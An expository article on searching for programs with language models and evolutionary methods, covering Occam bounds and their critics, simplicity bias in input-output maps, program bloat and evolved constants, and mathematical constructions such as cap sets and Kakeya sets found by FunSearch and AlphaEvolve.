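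The method gives a language model 100 labeled examples and asks for up to five Python programs. It runs these on another 100 unseen examples and keeps the program with the fewest errors. The table shows accuracy on 10,000 new inputs of the same length for six of the 13 tasks. The language model is GPT-5-Thinking, which OpenAI released in 2025. The gradient column gives the best result among several smaller models, trained from scratch or fine-tuned on the same 200 examples.

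| Task | Gradient training | Programs, model without tools | Programs, model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 100 bits | 52.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of ten secret bits | 51.3% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Palindromes | 51.6% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Prime numbers | 58.9% | 52.9% | 100% |
| Numbers 47 less than a prime | 60.3% | 64.0% | 80.6% |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 51.2% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

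With tools that let it write and run code before answering, the model reached 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. When Singhal and colleagues had it use the same tools to predict labels directly instead of writing a program, it got 79% on the task with ten secret bits. Gradient training also failed on that task, even with more data. A model with 75 million parameters learned 100,000 examples perfectly but scored 50.7% on new ones. If a short program had fit the same examples, the bound would have guaranteed an accuracy above 99%.

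These large differences are evidence for searching among programs more than for preferring short ones. The method never penalizes length. It relies on the second set of examples, so the union bound only has to cover five programs. If one of them makes no mistakes on those 100 examples, its error rate is at most ln(5/0.05)/100, or 4.6%, with 95% confidence, regardless of its length.

The failures also have little to do with program length. Recognizing numbers 47 less than a prime takes only one more addition than recognizing primes, yet accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. FunSearch had similar trouble with numbers five less than a prime. The hash task also has a short program, because Python's standard library includes SHA-256, but no method found it. On five tables of real data, where there may be no short exact rule, the method was competitive with standard ones but came first on only one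 table.

### Programs that compress and predict

Silva's theoretical results concern the computation that search requires, but Silva also ran an experiment that takes program length into account. The system searches for programs that generate a given sequence, and it accepts a program only if it passes two tests. First, the program must reproduce all the visible terms and be shorter than a fixed encoding of those terms. Second, a vote among the programs that fit, using Solomonoff's weights, must predict every hidden term correctly. The hidden block contains a quarter of the sequence or 20 terms, whichever is more.

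The 3,914 candidate sequences came mainly from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and from cellular automata, which are simple rules for updating a row of cells. The search compressed and correctly predicted 2,383 sequences, compressed 17 without predicting them correctly, predicted 27 without compressing them, and did neither for 1,487. Its predictions were therefore right for 99.3% of the 2,400 sequences it compressed. The central column of the cellular automaton Rule 30 looks chaotic, but a 74.5-bit program reproduced its 375 visible bits and all 125 hidden ones.

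Silva counted the sequences that met only one condition as failures. For 27 of them, the search found correct programs that predicted the hidden terms, but there was too little data to pass the compression test. One such sequence records whether the number of divisors of *n* is odd or even. Its program predicted every hidden term but missed the compression test by 0.45 bits. When the sequence kept more information about each term, a program of 97.7 bits passed easily. Silva accepts such losses because a missed result does less harm than a wrong claim. The test exists to catch the other 17 cases, in which a program shorter than the data fit every visible term but the vote got at least one hidden term wrong.

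As a control, Silva shuffled the terms of 321 sequences. The test accepted none of the 201 whose shuffled terms were close to random. It accepted six of the other 120. Those six were all nearly constant or strongly biased, so a short program could still describe them.

The 99.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the candidates are copies of each other. The 2,383 successes cover only 606 distinct sequences out of 2,095. The experiment also doesn't compare short programs that fit with long programs that fit, because in many of the failures the search found no program that fit. But it shows that when a program was shorter than its data, it nearly always captured the rule.

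### Is it shortness that earns the guarantee?

The proof of the Occam bound uses program length only to ensure that the weights 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup> add up to at most 1. Any other weights with that property would work just as well if they were fixed before seeing the data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made essentially this point in 1978, before the theorem appeared in 1987. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument*, quotes Pearl's remark that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", since any set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. Pedro Domingos repeated the criticism in 1999. He defended only a weaker razor, which lets people choose the simpler of two models that predict equally well because it is easier to understand or takes less computation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*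 (2023) concludes that the 1987 paper "turns out not to really be about Occam's razor at all".

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, gives an extreme example. Suppose all programs are numbered in order, and we consider only those whose number is *k* to the power *k*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such programs, and the one for *k* = 7 is already about 2.3 million bits long. Yet if one of the 168 fits all 1,000 examples, the union bound limits its error rate to 0.8%, compared with 28% for the 400-bit program. These programs do have short descriptions of another kind, because a few lines of code can compute each number and run the corresponding program. But the same guarantee would hold for 168 programs of random text if someone wrote down the list before seeing the examples.

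Herrmann (2020) proved a formal version of this point in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the theory of learning that the 1987 result belongs to. Herrmann defines an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses, and shows that it needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm that considers equally many simple ones. So if the original theorem justified preferring simple hypotheses, Herrmann's would justify preferring complex ones.

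Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses to choose, because a hypothesis can have infinitely many representations, each longer than the last. Their better argument is that a set of hypotheses is useless unless it contains something close to the truth. An Occam algorithm can start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until one fits, and if the true rule has a finite length, the algorithm will eventually reach it. Almost certainly, none of the 168 random programs would fit. Shalizi, in a later comment, still thinks that the Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined, and adds that both they and Occam algorithms depend on the choice of representation.

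Despite this exchange, Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem doesn't show simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They see length as a practical way to organize a search when nothing else is known about the answer.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives simplicity a somewhat larger role. To have a guarantee while considering a very rich set of rules, a learner has to divide the set into smaller classes and penalize the richer ones. This is good advice even if the world is complicated, because it is a strategy for learning and not a claim about the world. But this simplicity is a property of classes of rules and depends on how many different patterns of labels a class can fit, whereas the length of an individual rule depends on the language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and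 Romeijn, 2026) considers similar bounds for compressed neural networks and points out that they are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code. That depends on the data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The critics seem right about the mathematics, but this only somewhat weakens the case for program search. If a short Python program fits enough independent examples, the guarantee holds without assuming that the world is simple. The theorem doesn't establish that such a program exists, which is the first step of the argument. Python is a good choice of code if the rules people are looking for tend to be short in it, while a random list is a bad choice because those rules almost never appear on it.

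### Larger sizes are not random draws

Mathematicians often want a construction that works for every *n*, but it is practical to score it only on small values, which are not a random sample of all sizes. Ellenberg and colleagues scored hypercube programs on every *n* from 10 to 50, which gave them no guarantee about *n* = 51. Even if they had drawn the sizes at random, the guarantee would have covered only the range they drew from.

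The 41 sizes are also too few. If each counts as one right or wrong answer, the bound falls below 1 only for programs shorter than 55 bits, or about six characters. This calculation understates the evidence, because producing a good pair of permutations by luck is much harder than guessing yes or no. Online bin packing is closer to the theorem's setting, because a generator can supply any number of random test cases.

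Solomonoff's weighting offers a better argument for larger sizes. A program that changes its behavior at *n* = 51 needs an extra clause, and even a ten-character clause adds 80 bits in plain text, so the version without it gets 2<sup>80</sup> times as much weight. But this argument only counts against arbitrary exceptions. FunSearch's starting function for cap sets contains none and still falls short from three dimensions on, which shows that a short rule can be exactly right for small *n* and wrong for large *n*.

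Experiments give this some support. Singhal and colleagues gave their method 200 examples of length 10 and tested the resulting programs on lengths up to 100. The programs stayed accurate, and on some tasks they worked at any length, while the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent fell to nearly 50%. Silva's test also required extrapolation, because the hidden terms came after the visible ones. But in both cases a single rule generated the data at every length, and nobody knows whether the largest cap sets follow a single rule.

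### A code chosen after seeing the data

The bound also fails if the code depends on the data. Suppose someone sees 1,000 random labels and then adds a one-character instruction to Python that prints them. The new program takes 8 bits and fits perfectly, so the formula gives an error rate below 1%, but the error rate on new random labels is 50%.

Philosophers know a version of this as the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, anyone can define a class that contains only the hypothesis that fits. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantee is about probabilities before the data arrive, and nobody could have known in advance to define that class.

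In program search this can happen without anyone intending it. In FunSearch, an early program revealed a symmetry, which the researchers then added to the skeleton. This was harmless because they wanted one particular object, which the evaluator could check directly. If they had wanted a rule for new inputs, the bound would have applied only if they counted the addition to the skeleton along with the evolved function, in a code fixed before the search. Otherwise they would have had to test the rule on fresh data.

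Silva used the same instruction set and settings for every sequence, but developed the system on 14 reference targets, some of which are also among the 3,914 candidates. Rule 30 is in both sets, which weakens its 74.5-bit program as evidence.

Language models make the problem harder to rule out, because their training text may contain the test data or a published solution. Singhal and colleagues drew the secret positions at random and randomly rescaled the real tables to make the model less likely to recognize them. Their second set of examples also guards against a code fitted to the first set. If the model wrote its five programs without access to the second set, the 4.6% bound holds whatever language and libraries it used.

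## What pushes a real search toward short programs, and what pushes it away

In a real program search, some influences shorten the text of the programs and some simplify the objects those programs produce without affecting the text, while others make the programs longer.

### FunSearch's preference for shorter programs

FunSearch groups the programs on each island into clusters, and two programs share a cluster only if they have identical scores on every input. To fill a prompt, it chooses clusters by score and then picks one program from each, with a preference for shorter code. In the code that Google DeepMind released, the probability of picking program *i* from its cluster is

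$$P_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the program's length in characters, and *L*<sub>min</sub> and *L*<sub>max</sub> are the lengths of the shortest and longest programs in the cluster.

The formula printed in the paper does the opposite. Romera-Paredes and colleagues define ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> as the *negative* of the length and give the probability as

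$$P_i \propto \exp(\tilde{\ell}_i / T), \qquad \tilde{\ell}_i = \frac{\ell_i - \min \ell}{\max \ell + 10^{-6}}$$

with *T* = 1. Since all the ℓ values are negative, so is the denominator, and this reverses the order. Take a cluster with one program of 600 characters and one of 900. The printed formula picks the longer program 62% of the time, while the released code picks the shorter one 58% of the time. The pseudocode in the supplement has the same error. It is presumably a slip in the notation, because the paper describes the rule as favoring shorter programs.

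Even with the right sign, 58% against 42% is a mild preference. Two lengths in a cluster can't differ by more than *L*<sub>max</sub>, so the shortest program is at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the longest. Solomonoff's weighting is far steeper. At eight bits per character, a difference of 300 characters is 2,400 bits, so the shorter program would get 2<sup>2,400</sup> times the weight.

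*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calculates such a weighting for 177,591 tiny programs that print sequences. A program that prints 1 forever takes 3.58 bits. A rule that computes each symbol from the previous two takes 20.43 bits and gets about 119,000 times less weight. Rules of this second kind make up more than 99% of the programs but only about 15% of the total weight. FunSearch's rule favors short programs too weakly to offset a majority like that. If a cluster has one program of 600 characters and nine of 900, FunSearch picks the short one 13% of the time, compared with 10% if it picked at random.

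Length also has no influence on the choice between clusters. FunSearch picks a cluster with score *s* with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where this *T* starts at 0.1, falls as the island fills up, and then resets. If the score is the size of a cap set, one extra vector makes a cluster at least *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked, however long its programs are.

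The preference therefore only matters when programs tie. Ties are common for cap sets in eight dimensions, because the scores are whole numbers and none exceeds 512. They become rarer if the evaluator scores many inputs or uses a finer score. For example, after FunSearch found the program that revealed the symmetry, Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved it further with a modified score. They subtracted a millionth of a point for each vector that was left out of the collection despite having a higher priority than some vector in it. Exact ties must have become less common under this score, and the resulting function was longer, with nine conditions where the original had four. (They wanted a function that was easier to interpret, and they found the longer one more helpful.)

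Length plays no part when FunSearch restarts an island either. If several top-scoring programs tie, it copies the oldest, not the shortest.

The evaluator rejects any function that calls one of the earlier functions in the prompt, so each function has to contain all of its own code. Without this rule, a new function could look very short by calling an earlier one and adjusting the result, because its length would not include the code it called.

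The published experiments don't show how much the length preference contributes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch without a skeleton, without evolution, with a single island and with one program per prompt, but never without the length preference.

### Limits on time and length

The evaluator gave each cap set program 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory. Limits for other problems were looser, up to 900 seconds and 64 gigabytes for the strings of numbers arranged in a ring of nine. At a billion steps per second, 30 seconds is 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> steps, so in Levin's measure running time adds at most about 35 bits to the length of any program that meets the 30-second limit. The limit rules out the exhaustive program, whose running time would add thousands of bits.

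A time limit doesn't favor short programs over long ones, because a long program that prints a stored list finishes almost instantly. If anything, the limit favors storing a result that would take too long to compute.

A limit on length pushes more directly toward short programs. In the 2024 keynote, Romera-Paredes listed two conditions for using a language model with an evaluator: solutions must be fast to check, and the code must be concise, "say, < 100 lines". At 80 characters per line, 100 lines hold 8,000 characters. Listing the 24-dimensional collection in full would take about a million hexadecimal characters, so the limit rules out a program that does this. The 512-vector cap set needs only 647 characters, so a program within the limit could still list it in full.

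The main obstacle to storing the answer in such cases is that nobody knows it. A language model would have to build up the list a few vectors at a time, with the evaluator scoring each attempt, which is ordinary search among objects, written in Python.

### Why random programs produce simple outputs

A search can produce simple objects even if nobody asks for them. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, illustrate this with monkeys typing at random. On a keyboard with *M* keys, a monkey types a particular string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/*M*<sup>1,000</sup>. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey can produce the string that repeats "01" 500 times by typing a 21-character program that prints it, which happens with probability 1/*M*<sup>21</sup>.

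A universal machine fed random bits produces an output *x* with probability roughly 2<sup>−*K*(*x*)</sup>, by a theorem in which *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. But most real systems are not universal machines, and *K* is uncomputable. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker version for any computable map *f* from a finite set of inputs to outputs, in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*.

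Their argument goes through data compression. A short program that has *f* and the size *n* of the input set can run *f* on every input and tabulate how often each output *x* occurs. From this table it can build a code with short codewords for common outputs, in which an output of probability *P*(*x*) takes about 1 − log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*x*) bits. The codeword, together with the short program, is a description of *x*, so common outputs must have short descriptions:

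$$P(x) \le 2^{-K(x \mid f, n) + O(1)}$$

If *f* is itself simple, having it for free hardly helps in describing a complex output, and *K*(*x*) can take the place of *K*(*x*|*f*,*n*). Dingle and colleagues then replace *K* with an estimate *K̃* from a standard compression algorithm, which gives

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the output. The slope *a* is roughly log<sub>2</sub> of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest value of *K̃*, so it can usually be worked out without fitting the line to the data. The table shows the constants for four maps, along with how unevenly the inputs are spread over the outputs.

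| Map from random inputs to outputs | *a* | *b* | Share of outputs that take half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA sequence to folded shape | 0.32 | 3.2 | under 0.1% |
| Parameters of a biological clock to its rhythm | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Random noise to a series of trading signals | 0.60 | −4.38 | 0.6% |
| Growth rules to a branching plant | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3% |

In all four systems, the most common outputs were simple and complex ones were rare. For the biological clock, most randomly generated outputs came within a factor of 10 to 100 of the bound. The plants are the closest case to program search, because each input is a small program, a rule of up to nine symbols that a computer applies repeatedly to draw a tree. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) later found the same bias in Richard Dawkins's computer-drawn "biomorphs". *Bounding phenotype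 transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists further examples, including finite state machines and deep neural networks.

Complexity sets only an upper bound on an output's probability, so a simple output can also be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) shows that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are that simple, which limits how often these outputs can occur in total. Complex outputs may also be more common as a group than simple ones, because there are so many more of them.

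The bias toward simple outputs disappears if the map from inputs to outputs is complicated. Dingle and colleagues multiplied random 32-bit strings by a fixed 32-by-32 table of random plus and minus ones and kept only the signs of the results. Half of the inputs still led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rest. Which outputs were common depended on the table's 1,024 random entries. When they instead built the table from one simple row, shifting it one place for each new row, the bias toward simple outputs returned.

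In program search, the map consists of the programming language, its libraries and the skeleton. The theorem is most informative when the map is simple compared with the object. This condition plausibly holds for the 24-dimensional collection but not for the 512-vector cap set, which takes fewer bits to list than it takes to describe Python.

Selection doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of tiles that stick together to form shapes. They gave the same maximum fitness to all 13,079,255 shapes made of exactly 16 squares. The 17 most symmetric shapes made up about 30% of the outcomes, about 230,000 times their share of the possibilities. How often a shape evolved closely matched how often randomly generated genomes produced it without any selection.

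Symmetric shapes were favored in this model because they need fewer parts of the genome to be right, which leaves the rest free to vary. Their genomes were no shorter than others, since every genome describes 16 tiles. Similarly, a long program with plenty of useless code can print a very simple object. Chance therefore gives a reason to expect program search to find structured *objects*, but not short *programs*.

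### What it costs to find a long program

Leonid Levin showed in 1973 how to find a short program without guidance. His method runs all programs in parallel and gives each program *p*, of length |*p*| bits, a fraction 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup> of the running time. If *p* needs *t* steps, the search takes at most about 2<sup>|*p*|</sup>*t* steps, so each extra bit can double the search time. For the best program, this bound is 2<sup>*Kt*</sup>, where *Kt* is Levin's time-bounded measure. A computer that runs a billion steps per second for a year gets to about 55 bits, or seven characters of Python.

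Levin's bound limits how slow the search can be. It leaves open whether a cleverer search could be much faster. Silva proves a lower bound for methods that learn about a program only from its score, which include evolutionary search. A program in this analysis has a number of fields, such as the choice of operation at each step. The coupling width κ is the size of the largest set of fields for which changing only some of them has no effect on the score, while changing all of them can improve it. If each field has *d* possible values and *m* combinations lead to an improvement, the number of candidates that the search has to score is, in the worst case, at least on the order of

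$$\frac{(d-1)^\kappa}{m}$$

Until all κ fields have changed, every candidate gets the same score as the starting program, so the scores cannot guide the search. In Silva's system, *d* = 54 for the choice of operations, so finding the one correct combination of five coupled operations would take about 53<sup>5</sup>, or 418 million, candidates.

This cost depends on coupling, which is not the same as length. In one family of problems, Silva varies the coupling width while keeping the number of unknown fields *k* fixed, with two choices for each field. The best possible search then needs an average of

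$$1 + \frac{k}{\kappa} \cdot \frac{2^\kappa - 1}{2}$$

candidates. With 20 fields, that is 11 candidates if the score responds to each field separately, 63 if the fields come in groups of five, and about 524,000 if all 20 have to be right at once. In each case there are exactly 20 bits to find.

Silva also proves what he calls a conservation law. Someone can make a search easier by reformulating the problem so that fewer fields are coupled, but the reformulation takes bits to describe. If *R* is the number of bits in its shortest description, *S* the number of candidates that remain to be scored in the worst case, and *N* the length of the sequence *s* that the program has to produce, then

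$$R + \log_2 S \ge \frac{\log_2(d-1)}{\log_2 d}\, K(s) - O(\log N)$$

For *d* = 54 the fraction is 0.995, so each bit of built-in knowledge saves at most about one bit of search. Suppose the shortest program has 200 bits and the search has time to score a million candidates, or about 2<sup>20</sup>. Apart from the logarithmic term, the other 179 bits have to come from knowledge built into the search.

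The law holds only if the score shows nothing except whether a program reproduces the whole sequence, and if exactly one program does so, with a description as long as it takes to pick one candidate out of the whole search space. FunSearch is far from meeting these conditions. Its scores are graded, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues say is when it works best, and many different functions produce equally good cap sets. Still, the arithmetic shows how little of a program can come from blind trial and error. A function of 600 characters has 4,800 bits as plain text, and a million samples account for only 20. In eight dimensions, only four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 vectors, but the extra runs add only about five bits. The language model, the skeleton and the graded score have to supply the rest.

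A search with a language model can also build a program in steps. If the model writes a particular continuation of a prompt with probability 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, it takes about 2<sup>*L*</sup> attempts to get it, so a million samples are enough for changes of up to about 20 bits in the model's own code. But the prompt already contains the previous programs, so changes can accumulate. A hundred successive changes of 15 bits each add up to 1,500 bits, and each takes about 33,000 attempts on average. The number of attempts needed therefore keeps the *changes* short. It limits the length of the whole program only if a long one would need a large change without intermediate steps that improve the score.

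### The habits of a language model

Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch produces regular solutions partly because its language model learned from human code. The best evidence that it favors regular solutions comes from a smaller relative of the 24-dimensional collection, with 792 vectors of 12 entries each. FunSearch found a full-size collection in three of five runs. All three were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of full-size collections are. Three full-size collections picked at random would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of all being symmetric.

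The source of this preference is less clear. Johnston and colleagues got an even stronger preference for symmetry from random mutations, without a language model or any human code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch with random mutations in place of the language model, but on a larger problem where they had already written the symmetry into the skeleton, so that comparison can't show whether random changes to code would have found the symmetry too.

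The language model helps a great deal. With Codey, two of five runs found the full collection of 3,003 vectors within 2.5 million programs. With random mutations, no run came within 240 vectors of it after more than 50 million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were still surprised by how well random mutations did, and they credit the skeleton and the evolutionary method.

Writing helpful code is a different skill from finding the shortest program for given data. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the second skill directly by giving language models a sequence of numbers and asking for the shortest Python program that prints it. The natural sequences were 128 bytes of audio, DNA or text. The synthetic sequences averaged 76 bytes and were certain to follow a rule, because they came from random programs in a small language made for the test, with operations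 such as repeating, reversing and interleaving lists.

The table compares GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with an eight-billion-parameter model that Yoran and colleagues trained on a million synthetic examples. The length columns cover only correct programs and show the compressed length of the program divided by the size of the data compressed with gzip, a standard tool. A value above 1 means that the compressed data is shorter than the compressed program.

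| Data | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, length | Trained model, correct | Trained model, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | under 0.1% | – |
| Audio, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 0.1% | – |
| Audio features | 83.8% | 1.33 | 0.1% | – |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 0% | – |
| Text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 0% | – |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 1.65 | 92.5% | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's high ratios on natural data may not reflect a failure of the model, because 128 bytes of speech may have no program shorter than the data. The results on synthetic sequences are stronger evidence. GPT-4o failed on more than half of them, and its correct programs were on average 65% longer than the compressed data. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open model in the test, was correct on 33.3%, with programs averaging 2.18 times the compressed length. Some programs were too simple to reproduce the sequence, while others repeated it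 in full in a complicated way, which makes them memorized solutions. Asking the models to reason step by step made little consistent difference, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did about as well as GPT-4o.

The trained model learned to write short programs, but only for the kind of data it had seen. Part of the difference in ratios also comes from how the programs were encoded. The model's ratio of 0.56 was helped by an encoding designed for the small language, whereas Yoran and colleagues compressed the Python programs with gzip, which is poorly suited to short Python programs.

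These models are two years old, and current ones are much better at programming, so the accuracy figures probably understate what is possible now. GPT-5-Thinking's success with the ten secret bits is not evidence about program length, though, because nobody asked it for a short program. The Kolmogorov Test shows that a model can learn from billions of lines of human code and still not reliably write the shortest program, even when prompted to.

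### Why evolved programs grow

In genetic programming, which changes programs at random instead of using a language model, programs tend to get longer over the generations without a matching gain in score. Researchers call this bloat and have proposed several causes. The most basic is that for any program, there are vastly more long programs than short ones that do the same thing, because useless code can take any form. A search that selects only for score therefore drifts toward longer programs.

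Useless code can also protect a program. If a program has ten lines that all matter, changing a random line nearly always affects the result. If it also has 30 lines that do nothing, three out of four changes are harmless, and more of its descendants keep its score. A harmless insertion can be any size, but a harmless deletion can't be very large because it has to stay within the useless code. When a search copies useful code into another program, it often copies the useless code next to it too.

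Designers can counteract this. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared the language model with random mutations that each insert one new operation and delete each existing operation with probability 0.1. A program with ten operations gains one and loses one on average, so without selection, program length would settle at around ten. This may have put random mutation at a disadvantage in the comparison, since some good functions are longer.

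A language model has no fixed rate of deletion. FunSearch labels the empty function in its prompt an improved version of the previous one, and an easy way to improve code is to add a special case. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) found that on three classes of benchmark problems, language models tend to write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that the added complexity sometimes makes the algorithm worse. They also found that models have recognizably different coding styles, so how fast programs grow may depend on the model.

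Programs may be more prone to growth when a system edits them instead of rewriting them, because old code stays unless an edit removes it. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for error-correcting codes for quantum computers. The language model proposed targeted changes to the best current program, typically adjusting exponents, adding new strategy branches or rearranging the control flow. Each new branch may add only a few lines and improve the score enough to justify them, but a program that accumulates branches is no longer one simple rule.

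Much of an evolving program's text is also arbitrary. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reran prompts that had led to breakthroughs. The model almost never wrote the same program twice, but the new programs typically recovered a substantial fraction of the original's score. The paper also reports that searches often repeat work they have already discarded, and suggests showing the model which code a program's ancestors deleted.

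Programs can also grow longer, from ten or twenty lines in FunSearch to hundreds in AlphaEvolve. A file of 300 lines with 40 characters each has 12,000 characters. The pairs of permutations for all 41 sizes in the hypercube search would fit into about 1,140 characters, so a program of this size could store every answer that the evaluator checks in under a tenth of its text. The length limit therefore wasn't what kept AlphaEvolve from storing the answers.

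Evolved programs grow, so the published version is often shorter than the one the search found. A well-known example is Lion, a rule for training neural networks that researchers at Google evolved in 2023, before FunSearch, using random mutations much like those described above. The search produced a program with redundant statements, which the researchers removed by hand, leaving a rule of a few lines. FunSearch's published functions and AlphaEvolve's hypercube program were also parts of longer programs, and people did the final shortening.

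### Constants in evolved code

Evolved programs also accumulate numerical constants. FunSearch's function for the 792-vector collection contains powers of 0.9 and 0.98, and the version with nine conditions adds penalties of 6.3 and 2.2. Another function in the supplement weights two of its terms by 0.01 and 0.04. No theory of these problems predicts such values. Changing a constant is among the smallest possible edits, so a search can easily try many values and keep any that help.

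Numeric constants take up little space but can hold a lot of information. A three-digit constant can hold about ten bits, so 20 of them can hold about 200, enough to encode quirks of the cases that the evaluator scores. How much of this capacity is used depends on the skeleton. A greedy skeleton uses only the order of the priorities, and many small changes to the constants don't affect that order, so they produce exactly the same object. Most of the digits in these functions may therefore carry no information about the object.

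*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* measured how much of a search consists of adjusting numbers. It took one program from the middle of a run and tuned its constants with Bayesian optimization, a standard method for choosing numerical settings with few trials. On mathematics problems, the tuned program often matched or beat the best program of the run. So the structural changes tended to come early, and much of the later progress was tuning that a simpler method could have done. If that pattern is common, the middle of a run may be a better place to look for a compact rule than the end.

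A search can also discourage special cases without measuring length. In the search for quantum codes, each program had to propose codes for grids of any size. To keep the search from settling on a solution for a single grid, the system kept a varied archive of programs, sorted by how many grid sizes they found good codes for and by the total number of good codes they found. A program that stores its answers can still do well in such an archive, but it needs another entry for every grid, while a general rule covers them all with the same few lines.

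## Mathematical constructions found by program search

Program search has found several mathematical constructions with the kind of structure the description-length argument predicts, and mathematicians have proved that some of them work at infinitely many sizes. It is harder to tell whether the searches succeeded *because* they searched among programs, since the program skeletons, the language models and human insight also contributed.

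### Cap sets and admissible sets

Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 vectors until FunSearch found one with 512. Earlier searches considered only sets of particular forms, and the previous record combined cap sets from lower dimensions in a complicated way. FunSearch worked without these restrictions, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave it no method for combining smaller sets. Only four of 140 runs found the 512-vector set, so a team that stopped after ten runs would have missed it about 75% of the time.

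The larger question is how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. If *c*<sub>*n*</sub> is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the growth rate, or capacity, is

$$C = \sup_n \, c_n^{1/n}$$

Attaching every vector of one cap set to every vector of another gives a cap set in the combined number of dimensions, so any cap set provides a lower bound on the capacity *C*. FunSearch's best-known discovery, a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, gives 512<sup>1/8</sup>, or about 2.181. It did not improve the lower bound, because the largest set in six dimensions, which has 112 vectors, already gives about 2.196.

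The progress on capacity came from admissible sets, which include FunSearch's collections of 792 vectors with 12 entries each and 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each. In an admissible set, no two vectors have nonzero entries in exactly the same positions, and any three vectors must share a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two zeros and a nonzero number. Mathematicians use these sets to combine small cap sets into very large ones. They had already found admissible sets with SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions, and so obtained a lower bound of 2.2180 on the capacity. FunSearch's set of 12-entry vectors raised the bound to 2.2184.

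The function that built this set treats entries 0, 4 and 8 as a group, and does the same with the other three triples. The researchers noticed the symmetry from this grouping and later built it into the skeleton. With the symmetry built in, a full-size set with 15 entries gave a bound of 2.2195, and the set with 24 entries gave 2.2202.

The search found these results much more reliably than the 512-vector cap set, as every run on admissible sets beat the earlier bound. The total increase from 2.2180 to 2.2202 adds 10% in size for every 100 dimensions. The best upper bound, 2.756, is still much higher.

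Other methods have since beaten FunSearch's bound. *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) lists a bound of 2.2208 by Eric Naslund. In November 2026, *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* raised the bound above 2.2292 by applying a theorem nine times, each time turning a proved bound into a better one. The gain over FunSearch's bound is about four times the gain that FunSearch made.

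### One program for many sizes

A cap set in eight dimensions is a single object, but in what Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves a problem for every size *n*. The program's score combines its results for many values of *n*. They hope the system will find good solutions for small *n*, spot a pattern in them and turn it into a general construction.

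Kakeya sets are one of the problems where this worked. Take all vectors with *d* entries, with arithmetic modulo a prime *p*. A Kakeya set contains a complete line of *p* points in every direction, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found several new constructions. One works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 or 17. Most of its points have the form

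$$\left(x,\ \frac{q_1+q_2}{2} - x^2 - \frac{p-1}{4},\ \frac{q_1-q_2}{2}\right)$$

where *x* is any number modulo *p*, and *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are squares modulo *p*, including 0. There are (*p* + 1)/2 such squares, so this part has *p*(*p* + 1)<sup>2</sup>/4 points. Two smaller parts complete the set, and the total is at most

$$\frac{p^3}{4} + \frac{7p^2}{8} - \frac{1}{8}$$

For *p* = 13, the formula gives 637 of the 2,197 points in the space, and the whole set has at most 697. A list of the points would grow with the cube of *p*, while the rule stays the same.

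Georgiev and colleagues passed AlphaEvolve's programs to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived formulas for the sizes of the sets and proved them. For one three-dimensional construction, another Google system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

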